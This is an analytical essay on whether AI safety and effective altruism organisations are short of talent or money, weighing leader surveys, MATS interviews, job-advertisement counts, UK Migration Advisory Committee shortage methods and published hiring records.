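- machine learning researchers who understand AI safety, above all those who can do field-defining work
- operations staff who can run a small nonprofit or academic institute and understand the long-term issues around AI
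- strategy and policy researchers who can bring order to questions that nobody has yet framed well
- people with the experience to hold influential government posts who are also knowledgeable about AI and dedicated to the issue

Nearly every item on the skill lists combines two things that rarely occur together. 80,000 Hours concluded that a talent gap may be evidence that most talented people can't easily contribute, because the more specific a profile is, the harder it is to fill. It also proposed replacing the choice between talent and funding with eight categories of bottleneck: funding, insights, awareness and support, political capital, coordination, community building, logistics and operations, and leadership and management.

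The surveys let leaders pick up to six skills that their organisation would need more of over the next five years, and up to six that effective altruism as a whole would need. In 2018, operations came first with 41 mentions across the two questions, followed by management (37), generalist research (33), government and policy expertise (30) and machine learning (30).

Only seven leaders wanted more policy experts for their own organisation, though 23 thought the movement needed them. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether those 23 had in mind jobs in government, jobs at policy organisations outside the movement, or new organisations. Their answers may reflect a real need, but they don't identify jobs that someone could apply for.

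Philosophers received two mentions in each of 2017 and 2018, which 80,000 Hours attributed to a glut of philosophy graduates in the movement. It is sensible to leave out a useful skill that isn't scarce, because the question was about needing *more* of a skill. The counts don't measure how large a shortage is, because a leader who wants one operations manager counts the same as a leader with five vacancies. People also tend to use the choices they are given. The 33 respondents in 2019 made 351 picks out of a possible 396, so most must have named five or six skills for each question, whether or not they felt that many shortages.

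Skill names can also be too broad. In its 2019 survey of people in effective altruism, Rethink Priorities found that 462 respondents, or 38%, already had at least three years of work or graduate experience in the skills that leaders most wanted. Yet 23% of respondents said that the difficulty of getting a job at an effective altruist organisation was a barrier to becoming more involved. Some of the 462 may have been content with what they were already doing, while others may have had experience in "management", for example, but lacked the judgement or knowledge of the field that employers wanted.

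The format had changed again by 2024, when Rethink Priorities asked the 25 leaders at the Meta Coordination Forum to rate from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit for each skill over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average rating, at 6.8, and philosophical training had the lowest, at 3.0. Management and media experience also rated highly, while many technical skills rated lower. Respondents disagreed considerably about most skills, though less about leadership, operations, and government and policy expertise.

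These ratings are about recruiting for the effective altruism movement, so even an AI safety laboratory's desperate need for machine learning engineers might not affect them. Leaders can also rate every skill highly, whereas a leader who may pick only six skills has to leave some out. If all 25 leaders rated leadership, its average of 6.8 means that at least 19 of them gave it the maximum, so the rating could hardly rise if the shortage of leaders got worse.

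### Asking AI safety organisations themselves

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 people in AI safety on condition of anonymity, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) uses the interviews to describe three types of researcher. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who choose experiments based on their own theories and often start new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and learn from each one what to try next. Amplifiers know enough to do research, but are most useful for managing people and projects or communicating.

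Demand for the three types depended on the employer. A technical organisation with fewer than ten staff had usually formed around one connector's idea, so it wanted iterators to pursue that idea and had little use for a second connector. Such organisations were generally short of money. By the time they had about 20 staff, they seemed to strongly need amplifiers. Safety teams at the leading AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced iterators who were also very good software developers.

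Many applicants to MATS and similar programmes hoped to be connectors. When interviewers asked one person whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" guy, the interviewee replied that there were already a lot of them around whose ideas weren't very good. Funders of independent researchers also saw plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals on a few established research directions. The field had too few researchers of one type and too many beginners of another, which a single rating for "talent" would have hidden.

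80,000 Hours asked again in 2025, this time only about AI safety. Barnes (2025) reports in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* that the people running AI safety organisations had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes gives no counts, so it is unclear how often each of these came up.

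Several of the same respondents thought that a talented person, or someone who had spent one to three years building a relevant skill, could learn enough about AI from a short course or a fellowship to get hired. This advice did not extend to technical research.

The next set of interviews was much less encouraging for technical research. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their main complaint was a lack of senior people to supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more juniors. Organisations therefore hire people who need very little supervision. They prefer candidates who have already worked with them or with a colleague they trust, because a hiring mistake would use up scarce senior time. This resembles the mentor example with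 the $7.5 million budget, in which juniors are idle while money goes unspent.

The most recent survey, about the whole field's priorities, was conducted in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security. Attendees answered questions about AI risk and where resources should go, and 59 of them agreed to let the organisers share their answers. The organisers reported broad agreement that the binding constraint on AI safety is talent, not funding. However, they based this on memos that attendees had written for the event. None of the survey questions they reported asked people to compare talent with money, so the published results don't show how many of the 59 would agree.

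Attendees rated whether the community should put more or fewer resources into addressing various risks "on the current margin", from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Ratings averaged +0.78 for the risk that a small group of humans uses AI to seize power and −0.14 for the risk that AI systems take over. When attendees could choose up to three of 14 areas that deserved significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, while advocacy and policy were among the most common choices.

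The attendees were answering a different question from the organisations that complain they cannot find senior technical researchers, so their answers conflict less than they seem to. A research director knows what would help the team, whereas the attendees were dividing resources among whole areas of work. One critic also suspected that attendees had interpreted "margin" differently, with some voting for more of everything and others assuming a fixed total, so that any increase required a cut elsewhere.

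### Has the shortage changed, or have the people and the questions?

| Study | Who answered | Method | Finding on what is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | 38 people, mostly effective altruist leaders, few of them in AI safety | 0–4 ratings; up to six skills | Talent 2.6, funding 1.1 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | 37 people from a similar group | 0–4 ratings; up to six skills | Talent 2.8, funding 1.5; operations the most wanted skill |
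| CEA, 2019 | 33 people from a similar group | 1–5 ratings with described ends; up to six skills | Ratings little changed; many comments about management |
| yams and colleagues, early 2024 | 31 people in AI safety | Anonymous interviews | Iterators; amplifiers at growing organisations |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 25 leaders of effective altruism's support organisations | 1–7 ratings of skills | Leadership 6.8, philosophical training 3.0 |
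| Barnes, 2025 | 38 people running AI safety organisations | Survey | Chiefs of staff, policy experience, Mandarin, Europeans who know AI |
| MATS, late 2025 | 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety | Interviews | Senior people who can supervise |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 people working on existential risk | Ratings of priorities; memos | Talent more than funding, according to the memos |

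The table's apparent shift from a general lack of talent to shortages of operations staff, then iterators, and now supervisors comes mostly from changes in who answered and what they could say. The first three surveys and the 2024 skill ratings are about effective altruism. The 2024 interviewees could not have named iterators before MATS had the term.

Some changes are plainly due to the list of options. In 2017 the most popular skill, with 41 mentions, was a single option covering good calibration, wide knowledge and the ability to work out what is important. Leaders probably still wanted good judgement a year later, but 80,000 Hours had split the option into three: setting the right priorities (25 mentions), broad general knowledge (9) and forecasting ability (12).

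The rise and fall in demand for operations staff is harder to dismiss. Mentions went from 23 in 2017 to 41 in 2018, then fell by 16 in 2019 after CEA adjusted for differences between the two groups. CEA thought the movement might have begun to close the gap, which is plausible because a few dozen hires can fill a shortage in a small field. Web developers were in demand in 2016, when 80,000 Hours first surveyed 16 organisations for *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). They received only eight mentions the next year, after some employers had hired the people they needed.

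The change in leaders' answers about operations may have other causes. 80,000 Hours had published an article calling operations management one of effective altruism's biggest bottlenecks, and leaders who read it before answering may have been more likely to select operations. The invitations also changed as the forum became smaller and focused more on building the movement. Even in 2019, more leaders wanted operations staff for their own organisation than thought the movement needed them. CEA recognised that the leaders might be wrong to believe others had solved the problem.

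People had worried from the start about who was invited. One 2017 participant, commenting under 80,000 Hours' *Survey of leaders in the EA community*, was unsure how well the sample represented the movement's leaders. To show that a shortage had changed, a survey would need to ask the same organisations the same question more than once and report their answers separately. None of these studies did so.

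MATS's two rounds of interviews come closest to a repeated study of AI safety. Demand for iterators was strong in both. Few organisations were interested in connectors in 2024, but by late 2025 a majority of the technical organisations expected them to become more valuable within two years. They were forecasting for a world in which AI does more of the routine experimental work, so their answers are weak evidence about hiring in 2025. The 2024 interviewees' predictions had shown no consistent direction. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally checked, though he thought such predictions were "directionally correct".

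The need for people who can manage and supervise is better supported than any of these trends. A leader asked for senior figures to mentor junior people in the 2018 comments, and the need came up again in 2019, in 2024 as a demand for amplifiers, and in 2025 as a lack of mentors. Leaders raised it even when the survey didn't list it as an option, so the wording can't have suggested it to them. The repetition shows that organisations in both effective altruism and AI safety have had trouble absorbing newcomers. It doesn't show a single shortage lasting seven years, because running an effective altruist charity and supervising research on neural networks are different jobs.

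### Explaining a shortage and counting it

The interviews are most useful for explaining how a shortage leads to its effects. In Teichman's account, a lack of supervisors leads employers to turn away promising juniors, through steps that an outsider could check. Unlike a talent rating of 2.8, his account predicts that an organisation that gains a good supervisor will soon take on more juniors, while one that gains only money will not.

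Interviews also reveal exceptions. Teichman found that internal headcount rules had kept some larger organisations from growing even though their teams clearly had room for more people, so training more mentors would not help them. Employers also disagreed about how long fellowships should be. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others preferred four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. If MATS had asked employers for an ideal length and averaged the answers, the result might have suited neither group.

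But MATS does not report how many of the 23 described the supervision problem, how many blamed headcount rules, or how many more juniors a typical senior researcher could take on. It calls the work "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". The 2024 report likewise presents a "distilled consensus" that its authors chose. Readers therefore can't tell whether the main finding comes from twenty interviews or from eight memorable ones, and have to trust that the interviewer gave proper weight to the less memorable answers.

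A better design would start with interviews to find out which explanations leaders give, then use a survey to ask every organisation which explanation applies to it and how many people it could hire if that obstacle disappeared. In 2018, 80,000 Hours considered doing part of this by interviewing fewer leaders at length, until their answers were stable and it understood what they meant.

*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* is based on eight interviews about hiring for operations and management. One reader objected that even careful questions cannot help if leaders don't know what they need, and that AI safety organisations are too inexperienced to define their needs, so they write the wrong job descriptions and screen out the wrong people. The reader would have preferred to ask people in mature fields how they had solved the same problem. An experienced research manager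 from industry might see that a laboratory asking for a brilliant scientist instead needs someone to run its meetings. But such a manager could also misjudge what is unusual about AI safety, so outside advice works best as a check on what leaders say.

### AI agents and the demand for junior researchers

The late-2025 interviews also covered a change that could make older findings about juniors obsolete. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards AI agents that build entire software features by themselves. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected the AI's bad designs, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical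 work and more people with research taste, meaning a sense of which problems are worth pursuing.

The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, reports that demand for iterators is beginning to shift, partly because coding agents lower the engineering barrier to AI research. This and Teichman's finding can both be true, because someone with good ideas and mediocre programming skills gains from an agent that writes the code, while someone who mainly wrote code for other people's ideas loses. However, the two accounts are not independent, since Kidd helped to guide and edit Teichman's report.

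Agents might also change the supervision problem. If they save senior researchers time, those researchers could mentor more people. But they could equally use the time to direct agents to do what a junior would have done, leaving the field with even less use for its surplus of beginners. The interviews can't show which will happen, and they date from late 2025, a long time ago for tools that change this fast.

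Job advertisements provide more recent but limited evidence. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) collected the 69 roles that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026, excluding the leading AI companies. Only 6%, or about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. This agrees with what employers told MATS, but it does not show that AI agents are the cause. A lack of supervisors would produce the same pattern without any AI, and a single day's advertisements cannot show whether junior roles used to be more common. A stronger test would repeat the count over several years and check whether junior roles disappear fastest in the work agents do best.

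MATS (2026) announced that in autumn 2026 it would move to three fellowships a year and add a track for people who want to found organisations or do field-building. The new track fits the demand for people who can lead. By also adding research places, MATS is betting that AI safety organisations will still have room for newcomers, or that the newcomers will soon be able to supervise others.

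## Why organisations' accounts of their own constraints can mislead

MATS asked employers what kinds of people they lacked, but it also trains people for those employers, so it had a stake in the answer. Most organisations that report on the field's shortages have a stake in what they report. Even leaders with nothing to gain can misjudge why a post is empty, because some causes are much easier to see than others.

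### Who gains from a reported shortage

An employer that says it is short of talent attracts more applicants, who bear much of the burden of unsuccessful applications. A training programme can cite a shortage when it asks for money to grow, and a grantee that reports a funding gap may get a larger grant. These incentives can distort the evidence even when everyone is honest, because a leader with several real problems can choose to mention whichever is most useful to report.

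In one small example, from *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek asked an AI governance grantmaker why foundations hire people with so little experience of political advocacy. The grantmaker replied that senior people usually do more good elsewhere, that experienced outsiders don't always work out, and that advocacy teaches less than one would think because its results are slow to appear and hard to interpret. These reasons may all be true, but the grantmaker had also entered the job early in their career, as Zurek discloses, so they were defending the kind of hire they had been.

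Some reports go against their author's interest, which makes them more credible. Teichman found that employers turn away promising juniors for lack of supervisors. This is awkward for MATS, which trains mostly newcomers, because a funder could take it as a reason to train fewer. But the finding also partly serves MATS's interest, because MATS can present its fellows as future supervisors, and cautious employers have more use for a programme that tries people out first.

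*A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, a job-seeker's critique of the effective altruism surveys, gives a clearer example. In September 2017 Carrick Flynn of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, wrote that even "extremely talented people" could not yet contribute directly to AI policy research, because others first had to sort out its basic questions and because institutions had little capacity to absorb newcomers. An employer seeking as many applications as possible would not have written this.

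The same critique quotes two leaders of effective altruist charities outside AI safety who disagreed with the survey averages. Peter Hurford, a co-founder of Rethink Charity, said he had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning down strong senior applicants. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save said his organisation lacked the money to add staff. Whether a statement goes against its author's interest depends on who is likely to read it. These statements might discourage a few applicants, but donors also learn from them that a gift would quickly fund a salary.

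The surveys partly answer the charge of self-interest. Most respondents ran organisations that depend on donations, which gave them a reason to overstate their need for money, yet they rated funding as the smaller constraint. However, 80,000 Hours published only averages and ranges, so no leader risked losing a donor by answering frankly.

### Organisations that nobody could ask

Only organisations that exist can answer a survey. Suppose people propose a hundred projects, funders back forty, and the other sixty never start. In a survey a year later, four of the forty say that money is their main constraint. That is 10%, although lack of money stopped or limited 64 of the original hundred. Some of the sixty were presumably bad ideas, so 64% would overstate the useful work lost, but we can't tell from the survey by how much.

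A shortage of founders is even harder to detect, because a project that nobody wants to lead may never become a proposal. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports no solid evidence on whether the field has too few founders. Zurek guesses that a few tens of AI safety organisations start each year, and knows of no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) that has published anything about a lack of promising candidates. Incubators and funders usually want founders with some credibility in the field, which people mostly gain through research. People who would run an organisation well but have no research record may therefore drop out before anyone counts them.

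Invitations narrow the sample further, since charities that were not invited could not answer. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* lists the 37 people who answered 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey. Three worked for 80,000 Hours itself and four for Open Philanthropy, so these two organisations supplied almost a fifth of the answers. For other parts of the field, there is little to sample. Zurek found almost no public information about hiring needs at AI policy organisations, or at foundations other than Coefficient Giving, so the lack of complaints from them is not evidence that they are fully staffed.

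This bias matters little for some decisions. Existing organisations are the right ones to ask if a funder wants to know who could use another researcher next month. But a funder deciding whether to support new organisations needs to hear from people whose projects failed to start. Funders already have the names and proposals of applicants they rejected, and could ask them whether the project went ahead anyway and, if not, what stopped it.

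### What a leader sees from the inside

Leaders who are hiring see the weak applications and disappointing interviews. They never meet the people who read the advertisement and decided not to apply, and few candidates will tell a prospective manager that the manager put them off. Weak candidates are therefore an easy explanation for a failed search. A poor job description, a narrow search or bad management could produce the same result, but leaders would see much less evidence of it.

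What looks like a shortage of people can be a difficulty in finding them, as a disagreement about field-building shows. Zurek wrote that there were "close to no pools" of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. A commenter pointed to the labour, religious, civil rights and environmental movements, noting that the Sierra Club is about 130 years old and has chapters in every American state. The commenter suggested that if AI safety organisations struggled to find such people, they might be looking in the wrong places. Zurek agreed that the people existed but said that employers had no obvious group to approach, and that searching by job title failed because few titles include the word "fieldbuilding".

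If that answer is right, organisations need better recruiting more than another training programme. But Zurek's original point partly holds, because an environmental organiser would lack the contacts and knowledge of AI safety that Zurek thinks even a junior field-builder needs. An organisation could test how much this matters by giving a few experienced organisers and a few insiders the same paid trial, then judging the work without knowing who did it.

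Leaders can also overlook a real shortage. When a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty, so outsiders see no vacancy. Zurek has heard of a few organisations that struggled for a long time to hire a leader, but substitutions like this make the scale of the problem hard to judge. The new director might even report a shortage of researchers, because their own move left the organisation with one fewer.

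### When nobody is good enough

When an organisation says that no applicant is good enough, that judgement depends on its hiring standard as well as on the applicants, and a lack of managers can raise the standard. In 80,000 Hours' example of the three candidates, C was not worth hiring because supervision cost as much as C's work was worth. If a second manager joined and halved that cost, C would add $50,000 a year without having improved.

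Standards differ even within one occupation. 80,000 Hours says people often move into grantmaking after becoming excellent generalists in a field, perhaps by way of management at an AI company. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving writes that even junior grantmakers can help develop its technical AI safety strategy, which he calls underdeveloped. Very few people in AI safety could make grants by the first standard, but many graduates of fellowships might qualify by the second.

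According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships leave places unfilled despite rejecting nearly everyone who applies. Zurek says the unfilled places in AI governance may mean that too few applicants meet the basic requirements. They could equally mean that the bar is too high, or that tired reviewers miss good people among thousands of applications. Even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so some rejected applicants would almost certainly have succeeded.

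Small organisations can still have good reasons to be strict about hiring, because a bad hire does them so much harm. To learn whether the hiring bar is right, a funder could fund a few candidates just below it and compare their work with that of people just above it.

Whether an organisation can find people who meet its standard also depends on what it pays. A friend who reviewed *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* observed that nobody says there are no onions, only that there are none at ten rupees a kilo. Similarly, a leader who can't find a good enough research manager has usually tried to hire only at the salary on offer.

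### Several reports, one source

Published work can repeat an earlier claim without confirming it, just as leaders in 2018 may have repeated the previous year's survey answers. 80,000 Hours was still citing Flynn's 2017 article in November 2018, fourteen months after he wrote it. A reader who found the claim in both places might have counted one ageing piece of evidence as two.

Zurek warns in the May 2026 review that organisations' accounts of their own constraints can mislead. The section on grantmaking relies heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and the other sections rely heavily on MATS and Ryan Kidd. Kidd also commented on Zurek's draft, helped to guide and edit Teichman's report, and gave the Cognitive Revolution interview. Somebody who reads about the lack of senior researchers in the review, the report and the interview has therefore mostly heard from one organisation.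 Zurek does mention separate confirmation from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, but BlueDot, like MATS, trains people.

Suppose a reader initially thinks a shortage is as likely as not, and that a report of one is three times as likely to appear if the shortage is real. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%, but three reports that repeat one observation would raise them only to 3 to 1, or 75%. The actual reports fall somewhere in between, because Zurek and Teichman each added something to what Kidd knew.

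MATS doesn't deserve blame for this, since it has published its findings while most employers have not. It also spoke to dozens of people, so its reports draw on more than one organisation's experience. But until other employers publish their own accounts, readers need to trace each claim to whoever first observed it and count it once.

### How labour economists treat employers' claims

Employers in many industries say that they cannot find skilled people. In the United States, such reports from employers' associations, independent bodies and government sources came to drive much of the debate about education policy. *Skill Gaps, Skill Shortages, and Skill Mismatches* (Cappelli, 2015) reviewed the evidence and found little support for a serious national shortage. A more common mismatch was that workers had more education than their jobs required. *Skills Gaps* (Donovan and Stoll, 2022), a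 briefing for the US Congress, reports that experts still disagree about how widespread the problem is, and that pay or working conditions may explain why some posts go unfilled.

These findings cover a whole national workforce, so a laboratory director could still struggle to hire one of the few people able to lead a particular kind of research. But they show that many employers can sincerely agree that there is a shortage when other evidence barely supports it.

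The British government has to decide which claims of shortage to believe, because employers can hire from abroad more easily when a shortage is officially recognised. It takes advice from the Migration Advisory Committee, a panel of economists and migration experts. The committee's *Assessing labour market shortages* (2017) notes that employer surveys capture only what employers choose to report, and uses them alongside three other kinds of evidence: pay, changes in employment and hours, and the balance between vacancies and unemployed workers.

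The method began with twelve indicators. An indicator typically counted as evidence of a shortage if an occupation's figure was at least 50% above the median for all occupations, and the committee treated the statistics as a whole as evidence of a shortage if a majority of the indicators met their thresholds. It didn't require all twelve because a shortage can take different forms. For example, staff may work longer hours at first and then reach a limit. It didn't rely on a single indicator because an indicator can rise for other reasons, as pay can when workers become more productive. The committee later fixed the thresholds at their 2008 values so that fewer occupations would appear short of workers in a recession.

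The Migration Advisory Committee's *Shortage Methodology review* (2023) simplified this to four charts for each occupation, covering pay, total hours worked, online vacancies per hundred workers, and people who used to do the job and might return to it. The committee planned to publish the charts before asking for evidence, so that employers could say where their experience differed and why. It also stopped combining the new indicators into one overall rank, because it thought such a rank could mislead.

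In the Migration Advisory Committee's *Temporary Shortage List Review* (2026), government departments made a case for 46 of the 82 occupations it considered. The committee compared their evidence with trends in wages, vacancies and hours since 2019, then discussed it at meetings with employers, trade bodies and trade unions. It recommended 28 occupations, each for only 18 months. Employers didn't necessarily invent the other shortages, because each occupation also needed a credible plan to recruit and train more British workers, and had to pass tests on exploitation and on whether migration was a suitable answer.

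An earlier dispute over teacher shortages shows why it helps to break a broad claim into parts. The committee accepted that there were shortages of computer science, Mandarin and general science teachers, according to EIN, a British immigration law website. It did not find enough evidence of a shortage of primary, nursery or special-school teachers. The Association of Teachers and Lecturers protested that unions had supplied compelling evidence of a crisis, and that a coming rise in pupil numbers would make it worse. The disagreement arose partly because the committee was assessing particular jobs and some of the union's argument was about the future of the whole profession.

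Employers had an interest in the outcome, but their written evidence appears to have contained real information. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, ranked the same 82 occupations with its own quantitative index. About 19 of the 28 that the committee recommended were in the top 30, compared with about ten expected by chance. The comparison is not a clean test of employers' honesty, because the committee had also used statistics and the index measured how hard foreign workers would be to replace.

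### Checks that a small field could copy

AI safety has no national statistics on its occupations, and most of its roles have too few people for averages to mean much. The Migration Advisory Committee discards figures based on samples of fewer than 25 and relies on qualitative evidence for small occupations. But the AI safety field is small enough that somebody could contact nearly every employer and list each vacancy.

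| What the committee does | What AI safety could do | Which distortion it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Shows employers the data, then asks where they disagree | Show leaders their own record of vacancies, offers and refusals before asking what holds them back | Incentives and attribution |
| Keeps its thresholds fixed over time | Ask whether a post is harder to fill than the same post was two years ago | Shifting standards |
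| Invites trade unions as well as employers | Ask rejected finalists, former staff and founders who were refused money | Selection and attribution |
| Counts people who have left an occupation and might return | Count former fellows who want work in the field and cannot find it | Standards |
| Asks whether employers have tried other remedies | Ask whether the employer has changed the pay, the job description or the search | Attribution |

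The first check is probably the most useful for the effort involved, because it requires only records that an organisation should already have. It works best with narrow claims that those records could contradict, such as an employer's claim that operations managers with two years' experience keep failing its work test. Almost any data would be consistent with a broad claim like "we are talent-constrained". The committee also tested its questions on employers, then called them to find out how they had interpreted the questions. Someone surveying a field with a few dozen important respondents could do this in a week or two.

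Small numbers make it easy to identify an organisation, and some leaders would refuse to publish how many candidates had turned them down. They might share those records in confidence with a collector who does not train, hire or fund people in the field. Few such collectors exist, so somebody would have to pay for one.

### Why a post stays empty

Even complete records would leave some questions that only people inside an organisation can answer. The Migration Advisory Committee notes that total hours in an occupation can rise either because employers are desperate for staff or because they have finally found some. It therefore still collects accounts from employers, which reveal problems that national data miss.

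Two AI safety organisations could each spend nine months looking for a research lead, with the same salary and number of applicants. At one, three finalists wanted the job but could not move to California. At the other, the founders could not agree on what the new person would lead. The two hiring records would look identical, but the leaders would know the difference, and offering remote work would help only the first organisation.

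## Vacancies, applicants and acceptance rates

Counts of applications, interviews and offers avoid some of the guesswork in surveys, because an employer can record them without judging what holds the organisation back. But each count measures something narrower than people often assume, and AI safety organisations publish few of them.

### What the numbers count

Posts that take longer to fill are over-represented among those advertised on any one day. Suppose an organisation fills one easy post a month, each after a month of advertising, and spends the whole year looking for a research lead. On any given day it advertises two posts, one of them hard to fill, even though twelve of the year's thirteen posts were easy to fill. The June 2026 snapshot of advertised roles probably has the same bias. If senior posts take longer to fill, they make up a larger share of the snapshot than of a year's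 hiring.

Job boards are also biased because whoever runs the board chooses what to list. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board in which nearly half of the jobs at AI companies called for information security skills. The companies evidently want people with these skills, but the figure doesn't show how many good candidates apply or how long the jobs stay open.

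Time to fill is closer to a measure of difficulty, though a post can also stay open because the employer is slow or isn't really looking. CEA, which doesn't work mainly on AI safety, published records for 12 roles it recruited for between January 2021 and April 2022. Five of the 12 were "expressions of interest", for which CEA took applications without actively trying to hire. These averaged 53 applications each and led to no hires. An outsider could have mistaken them for posts that CEA was trying to fill but had found no suitable applicants for.

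The number of applicants per post depends heavily on advertising. CEA's first search for a product manager drew 52 applicants. A later search for another product manager was also listed on some job boards outside effective altruism and drew 113. A CEA employee pointed out that the larger pool would make the job look more than twice as selective, although the hiring standard had hardly changed. Applicant counts also include many hopeless applications. The role mentioned at the start had more than 1,200 applicants, but a commenter who works on careers in animal advocacy replied that over 800 of those applications were nonsense or showed very little effort.

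Acceptance rates depend on which applications and posts the employer counts. CEA first reported that it had hired 2.4% of applicants for its regular roles. A reader noticed that this left out a role CEA had failed to fill, and including it lowered the rate to 1.85%. The two percentages imply that the unfilled role had roughly 85 applicants, well above the average of 54, so a large pool of applicants evidently doesn't guarantee a hire.

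Refused offers are informative because the employer had already found somebody suitable. For product managers at fast-growing technology companies, data from the recruiting software company Ashby suggest that about 8% of applicants received an offer and only half of those took the job. Everyone who received an offer for one of CEA's regular roles accepted it. If half of an AI safety organisation's offers were refused, it would have reason to look at its pay or location before concluding that good candidates don't exist.

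The most useful figure would be the share of applicants the employer would have been willing to hire. Employers rarely publish it, and many never learn it because they stop assessing applicants once they have filled the post.

### Open Philanthropy's search for research analysts

The fullest public account of a single hiring round comes from Open Philanthropy, which set out in February 2018 to hire generalist research analysts to work across its causes, of which AI was only one. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes a résumé screen, three remote work tests, an interview and a three-month in-person trial.

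| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | No published total; one applicant mentioned "many hundreds" |
| Had a very strong résumé and seemed to share the organisation's aims | More than 100 |
| Did best on the work tests | 58 |
| Received an invitation to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Got the job | 5 (4 after the trial, 1 without it) |

Muehlhauser, who led the recruitment, thought the available talent was "quite strong" and that Open Philanthropy's ability to assess and use it was weak. He suspected that several of the people it turned away could excel there in future. An outsider looking at the table might infer instead that most of the hundred applicants with strong résumés couldn't do the work. Muehlhauser's view deserves some extra weight because he was criticising his own organisation.

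The hiring team had usually needed two months to judge a candidate's fit, and Muehlhauser doubted it could cut this to much less than four to six weeks. Much of the work was new to Open Philanthropy itself. For example, it wanted analysts to evaluate its past grants but was still working out how, so it had no finished evaluations to show the candidates. He expected proper training materials and examples could take years to complete.

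Open Philanthropy borrowed some of its hiring tests from GiveWell, which had refined them over years. These seemed fair and reliable but less relevant to the job. A new test, in which candidates assessed a possible grant, was more relevant but may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas. Trialists also found the programme more stressful than the organisers expected. A strong candidate could have failed at any of these points for reasons largely unrelated to how well they would have done the job a year later.

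The account also shows that the number of applicants is a poor measure of the supply of people. Muehlhauser thought that about 15 (26%) of the 58 applicants who did best on the tests, and three of the five people hired, might not have applied without encouragement from Open Philanthropy. If the organisation had only advertised the job, it might have received nearly as many applications but lost more than half of the people it hired. None of the 58 came through cold outreach, and 90% had heard of the job from several sources within the organisation's existing networks. About 30% of them needed a visa to work in the United States, which was fairly hard to arrange at the time, so some good candidates may have been difficult to hire.

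Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that Open Philanthropy was hiring research analysts again in 2019, but had not advertised the jobs publicly and planned to try out far fewer people at a time. A count of advertised vacancies would therefore have fallen to zero while the organisation was still looking for the same kind of employee.

### Twenty applications and no offer

*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) describes the same job market from an applicant's perspective. Its pseudonymous writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. In the year before publication, the writer applied for 20 positions in effective altruism, including the Open Philanthropy job, and got none of them. The positions concerned the long-term future, building the movement or activities such as grantmaking, and only some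 were related to AI.

The writer had heard that the movement urgently needed people. After 20 applications, the message seemed to be "we meant capable people. Not you." Nobody had literally said this, the writer knew, but every organisation had also rejected several other high-achieving applicants the writer knew. Muehlhauser replied that the writer was probably unusual in having applied so often and for so long, but was right about the competition for such jobs. He had turned down "tons of applicants with quite impressive resumes" himself.

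The details are more informative than the score of 0 out of 20. The writer abandoned three applications, one employer decided to hire nobody, and another never replied. The other 15 were rejected, including one for a grant rather than a job. The writer seems to have reached the last stage in five cases, which suggests that several employers took the application seriously but preferred somebody else. The listed hours total 298, or about seven and a half working weeks, including 50 hours on one research programme and 32 on each of two in-person trials.

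Other applicants added their records in the comments. One spent at least 101 hours on applications in 2018 and got a place on a research programme at the Future of Humanity Institute. Another spent about 70 hours interviewing and a further week and a half on a paid trial, then took a job at CEA. People with a painful or surprising story are more likely to write about it, so we can't infer from these accounts what usually happened.

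Applicant counts leave out people who could not afford to apply. The applicant who reached the Future of Humanity Institute had started with savings of more than $10,000 and could move back in with well-off parents if necessary. Open Philanthropy tried to reduce this barrier by paying for work tests, and the applicant CEA later hired received $1,100 for them. Smaller employers may find it harder to pay applicants for work tests.

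### How selective the fellowships are

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives the broadest figures on fellowships for 2026. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to graduate from research programmes that year. Zurek also counted roughly 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships and guessed that they produced a few hundred fellows a year, perhaps around 500. The review also reports acceptance rates below 3% and empty places, based on Zurek's own research, which was still unpublished when the review appeared. Without that research, readers can't tell which programmes these were, or whether each rate counts everyone who started an application or only those who finished.

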